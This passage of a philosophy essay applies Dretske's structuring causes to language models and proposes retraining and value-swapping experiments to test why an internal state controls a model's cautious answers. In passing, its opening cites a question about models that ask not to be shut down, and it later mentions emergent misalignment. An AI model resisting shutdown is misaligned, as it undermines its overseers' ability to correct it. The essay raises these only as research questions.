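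There seems to be no published work that connects training-data attribution with structuring causes, so the connection made here is an inference from two separate literatures. Some researchers ask similar questions without using Dretske's terms. Matlin and colleagues call for the study of "capability provenance", which connects an ability to the data and training conditions that shaped it, and Biderman and colleagues want a science of how behaviors emerge in training. The closest work is a forum post, *Influence functions*, which raises the question of whether a model that requests not to be shut down has learned that this is a good strategy for pursuing goals, or was simply trained on many texts in which AIs make the same request.

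### An experiment for each claim

Testing a structuring explanation requires a different experiment for each of its three claims: that past data made C cause M, that C indicated F during training, and that C came to cause M because it indicated F.

Researchers can test whether past data made C cause M by removing the data and retraining the model. They should then use activation patching to compare C's control over M in the original and retrained models, because the retrained model might give the same answers even if another internal state now causes them. Influence estimates can suggest which texts to remove, but they are not reliable enough to replace retraining when the texts form a large, related group.

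Unlearning, an alternative that requires less compute, trains the finished model to suppress what it learned from the texts. Matlin and colleagues warn that the suppressed behavior can return when the model trains on independent facts, and that unlearning can also damage related knowledge. Unlearning therefore doesn't reliably show what the model would have been like if it had never seen the texts.

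Researchers can test whether C indicated F without retraining the model. They can run saved copies of it on its original training texts and count how often F was true when C was active. Barez and colleagues note that the Pythia models' training texts are public, as are copies of the models from many stages of training, so this test is possible for them.

Suppose a sample of 10,000 training texts contains 1,000 about medicine and 4,000 in formal prose. C is active in 900 of the texts, of which 810 are about medicine and 855 are formal.

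| Condition | Share of all texts | Share of texts where C is active |
|---|---|---|
| About medicine | 10% | 90% |
| In formal prose | 40% | 95% |

C indicates both conditions, and we can't determine from the counts which of them led training to connect C to cautious answers. The counts should also come from copies of the model saved before C gained control of those answers, because training may have changed what C responds to.

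Researchers can test whether C gained control because it indicated F by breaking the correlation between C and F, keeping everything else the same, and training again. With a rat, they would have to produce its perceptual state at random times, whether or not the light was on. With a network, they can replace C's value on each training text with its value on another text. The texts and the feedback stay the same, and C is active just as often, but it no longer indicates anything. If C originally gained control because of what it indicated, it should now gain much less control.

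### A complete design

Swapping C's values between random texts breaks its correlation with both medicine and formal prose. To separate the two, researchers can swap values only between texts on the same subject. C then indicates medicine as reliably as before, but it carries no information about a text's style beyond what the subject provides. Swapping only between texts in the same style instead preserves C's correlation with formal prose and removes any information about the subject that the style doesn't provide.

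Suppose a small model becomes cautious about medicine during fine-tuning. In a checkpoint saved beforehand, C is already active on medical texts but doesn't affect caution. Researchers could fine-tune copies of this checkpoint in seven ways, each with five data orders, for a total of 35 runs. The data would need to include some informal medical texts and some formal texts on other subjects. After training, the researchers would stop the swaps and use patching to measure how much C controls cautious answers.

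The last three columns of the table show how much control C should gain if it was recruited because it indicated medicine, because it indicated formal prose, or for some reason unrelated to what it indicated. "Weak" means clearly weaker than with the original data.

| Training | Medicine | Formal prose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the original data | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spread caution evenly over subjects, but keep it as common in formal prose | Weak | Strong | Strong |
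| Edit the same number of random texts, leaving caution as it was | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Swap C between any texts | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Swap C between texts on the same subject | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Swap C between texts in the same style | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Swap an unrelated internal state between any texts | Strong | Strong | Strong |

Editing random texts and swapping an unrelated state are controls. If C gained little control in either case, that intervention would be disrupting training generally, and the other results would be weak evidence.

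The explanation in terms of medicine would be wrong if C gained as much control with random values as with its original ones, because what C indicated would then have made no difference. It would also be wrong if C kept its control when the researchers swapped values within a style but lost it when they swapped values within a subject, in which case formal prose would be the better explanation.

Spreading the caution over all subjects would be less decisive, because even if C still gained control, the medical texts might have formed the link in the original run and other texts in the new one.

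The model might remain cautious about medicine in all seven cases, because training could connect caution to a different internal state. This would not count against the explanation, which is about C.

If researchers replaced some of these runs with influence estimates, a prediction could fail because the explanation was false or because the estimates were inaccurate. Matlin and colleagues recommend checking such estimates against retraining in small models before rejecting an explanation.

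The design requires a state C that exists before it gains control of M. It would be much harder to apply to pretraining, where C and its connection to M often form together. Swapping C's values from the start might then prevent C from forming. The backtracking direction in Llama would be a promising candidate for this design if researchers knew what it indicates.

### Does meaning come too late?

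Dretske wanted to show that meaning itself can help explain behavior. A soprano's high notes may shatter a glass, he wrote, but the meaning of her words plays no part in shattering it. According to *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, he thought we should reject any theory on which the meaning of a belief is equally irrelevant to behavior.

Ludwig argues that Dretske's own theory fails this test. C acquires the function of indicating F only once it has come to cause M, so its having that function can't explain why it came to cause M. What explains this is that C indicated F earlier. In slightly simplified form, the rest of Ludwig's argument runs as follows:

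1. On Dretske's account, "C represents F" means that C causes some movement because it indicated F.
2. Suppose that C's representing F explains why C causes M. It must then also explain why C causes some movement, since M is a movement.
3. But according to the definition, what explains this is that C indicated F. The fact that this is the explanation is not a further cause.

Dretske could avoid the problem by saying that "C represents F" means only that C indicated F in the past. But almost everything that has lasted for any length of time has indicated something, so almost everything would then represent something.

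Dretske replied, in a comment on an earlier version of the paper, that meaning is relevant because it points to the real cause. When we say that C represents medicine, we point to the fact that C indicated medicine while it was being connected to M. Ludwig answers that, if so, reasons are not causally relevant to behavior, and asks why we don't just mention what C indicated.

Calling C a representation of medicine identifies which of the many things it indicated led to its recruitment. The swapping experiment could show whether that identification is correct. But it could not show that representing medicine had an effect beyond that of having indicated it, because any change to the training that removed the representation would also change the indication or its role in learning. Ludwig's objection about causation therefore seems right, and no retraining result could answer it.

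Dretske's later position may concede part of this. In *Mental Causation* (1999), he denied that the reasons that explain behavior cause it. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* also separates reasons from causes, partly because Dutch uses different words for them. A thermostat turns on a furnace because the room is cold, and a duke stands up because the queen has entered. In Dutch, "doordat" fits only the thermostat and "aangezien" only the duke. This shows that "because" covers more than one kind of explanation. It doesn't show that a reason can't also be a cause, and no experiment on training data would settle whether it can.

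Ludwig also points out that a structuring explanation need not mention meaning or indication, since we could describe how an animal's nervous system came to be wired entirely in terms of neurons. For a network, we could list every gradient step. Retraining can show whether those particular steps mattered. If C gains control whenever it indicates medicine, across many different texts and data orders, and doesn't gain control when it doesn't indicate medicine, then a general explanation in terms of indication adds something the list leaves out. The two descriptions can be compatible. Ludwig's example is a computer resting on a desk, which we can explain by the desk's solidity or by the electrical forces between their surfaces.

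### Correlation or coincidence?

Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, also conclude that meaning is not the structuring cause. They first argue that Dretske's theory commits him to dividing meanings so finely that the result is deeply counterintuitive. They then argue that even these meanings could not be the structuring causes, because the information that C carried is a better candidate. Finally, they reject the information too and conclude that the real structuring causes are facts of co-instantiation, that is, the occurrences of C and F together.

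Two properties can be co-instantiated in the training texts without one carrying information about the other. Suppose two large text collections each supply the same 1,000 training texts, in which C is active only when the subject is medicine. The pattern continues in the rest of the first collection, but in the rest of the second C is active on every subject, so the match in the training texts was luck. C was a dependable sign of medicine only in the first collection. Yet two models with the same starting weights and data order would end up identical, because training depends only on the texts used.

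This supports Hofmann and Schulte without needing an experiment. Once the actual texts are fixed, the result is the same whether or not the correlation was dependable. The *Aplysia* case is similar, since an electrode could activate the sensory neuron at the right times without any touch.

But a dependable correlation can still explain why C and F occurred together. To test this, researchers could draw 1,000 new texts from each collection and train again. C should gain control again only with texts from the first collection. The correlation would then be a more distant cause, acting through the particular texts as the electrician acts through the wiring. This would leave a role for indication in the explanation, though not for meaning.

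### Monarchs, viceroys and sick horses

Even if indication explains why an internal state C gained control of behavior, it may not determine what C represents. Lockery and Stich discuss Dretske's example of birds and butterflies. Most monarch butterflies taste foul because they store a substance from the milkweed they eat, and birds learn to avoid them. A few monarchs taste fine, as do viceroys, which look like monarchs. A bird that has learned to avoid monarchs avoids all of these butterflies, because they all activate the same internal state C. C could represent foul-tasting monarchs, all monarchs, or both monarchs and viceroys.

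Dretske's rule is that C represents the condition that explains its recruitment, which seems to be the foul-tasting monarchs. Lockery and Stich object that if a rat got food for only some of its presses while the light was on, the same rule would make its C represent only the flashes of light that led to food. But the rat can't tell those flashes from the others, and it presses during all of them. If C instead represented everything that activates it, C could never misrepresent anything, and Dretske's account must allow for error.

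The same problem could arise for a model that is cautious about medicine if C is also active on questions about sick horses. When the model answers cautiously about a horse, it could be mistaking the question for one about human medicine or correctly representing it as one about health. Retraining without texts about horses might show that they played no part in C's recruitment, just as a bird could learn to avoid monarchs without ever meeting a viceroy. This would help explain C's control over the answer, but we still wouldn't know whether the answer about the horse was a mistake. That depends on whether we define what C represents by what led to its recruitment or by what activates it now.

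The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection that learning has no principled end point. Without one, we can't say that an animal's state acquires its meaning during learning and misrepresents only afterward. The objection has less force for a network whose weights stay fixed after training, although its developers can always start training it again.

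The other objection is about a student who learns to recognize dogs. Just after the lessons end, the student sees a fox, which causes the same internal state as dogs do. The fox would have had the same effect just before the lessons ended, so perhaps the student had learned to recognize anything that is either a dog or a fox, in which case the response was not a mistake. One could check the equivalent claim about a network by showing a fox to a copy saved just before the end of training, but the result would only confirm what Fodor already assumes. Appealing to what the teacher meant to teach would not help Dretske either, because he wanted to explain meaning without presupposing anyone's thoughts.

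In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that existing theories have not solved this problem of indeterminacy and proposes a new one based on explanation. Experiments could help apply such a theory by showing what explains recruitment, but they could not show that recruitment determines meaning.

### One belief, many behaviors

Ludwig also objects to Dretske's account on the grounds that one belief can lead to many kinds of behavior. Someone who believes you insulted them might do nothing, insult you back, hit you, or quietly plan to embarrass you. What they do depends on their temperament and on their other beliefs and desires, which keep changing. If C came to cause M because it indicated F, this history explains why C causes M, but not why C later causes some different behavior, M′.

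Dretske could say that learning recruits C for a broad role, in which its effects depend on the person's other states. Ludwig doubts that reinforcement could produce such a role. A reward affects an animal only through immediate stimuli, so it is unclear how the reward could fit C's role to the distant conditions C indicates.

Retraining helps more with this objection than with the others. Pretraining adjusts a state's effects on many kinds of text rather than rewarding a single movement, so a state that indicates medicine could help a model predict technical terms in one context and warnings in another. This helps explain how training could give C a broad role.

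Researchers could also test whether C's history explains a new behavior. They could fine-tune a model so that C comes to control how cautious the model's answers are, then give it a task that was not in the fine-tuning data, such as choosing headlines for medical news. If patching showed that C also influenced the choice of headline, they could repeat the fine-tuning with C's values swapped between texts. If C then no longer influenced the headlines, the fact that C indicated something during the original fine-tuning would help explain a behavior that the fine-tuning data did not include.

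Emergent misalignment suggests that such transfer is possible, since fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad advice can strengthen features that affect answers on unrelated subjects. But a positive result would count as recruitment only under a broader definition than Dretske's, and it would not show that C combines with other states the way a belief combines with desires.

### A model without a past

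If structuring explanations are about learning, it is unclear how they could apply to something that never learned. Ludwig imagines a person who has existed for only five minutes. If this person opened a window, we would still say they did it because they wanted fresh air and thought that opening it would help. On Dretske's account, this explanation would be false, because the person's internal states have no history of recruitment. If five minutes seems too short for someone to have thoughts, Ludwig says the person could instead have existed for thirty years, as long as their dispositions did not come from recruitment.

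Philosophers more often discuss Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. According to *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, this example is the main reason the author's colleagues reject theories that base meaning on evolution and learning. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* defends the reply that such theories are partly empirical and are not meant to analyze our ordinary concepts. If so, strong intuitions about imaginary people are not enough to refute these theories.

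With neural networks, such cases need not be imaginary. Three models could have the same weights but very different origins:

- **A copied model.** Someone trains a model and copies its weights to another computer. The training data still explains why C causes M in the copy, because different data would have given the copy different weights.
- **A hand-written model.** A programmer chooses every weight. The structuring cause is the programmer's work, as it was the electrician's for the thermostat. If the programmer connected C to M because C indicated F, this is part of the explanation, but it depends on the programmer's own beliefs.
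- **A chance model.** A random number generator happens to produce the same weights. Although C may indicate F and cause M, C does not cause M because it indicated F.

The copied model differs from the five-minute-old person because it has a training history, even though the training happened on another computer. The chance model is the closest parallel to that person. *The Vector Grounding Problem* holds that whether a model's states refer to the world depends on whether learning selected them for carrying information that guides successful behavior. The chance model seems to fail this condition, even though it would give the same answers as the copied model.

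Retraining can test only the explanation of the copied model, since no training data produced the other two. Further training would not distinguish the models either. If all three were trained the same way on the same new texts in the same order, their weights would remain identical at every step. So any function that C acquired from its history would make no difference to what the copied model did or learned next. This supports Ludwig's conclusion about meaning without relying on intuitions about a five-minute-old person. But it doesn't count against the three claims in a structuring explanation, which are about how the trained model came to have its weights.
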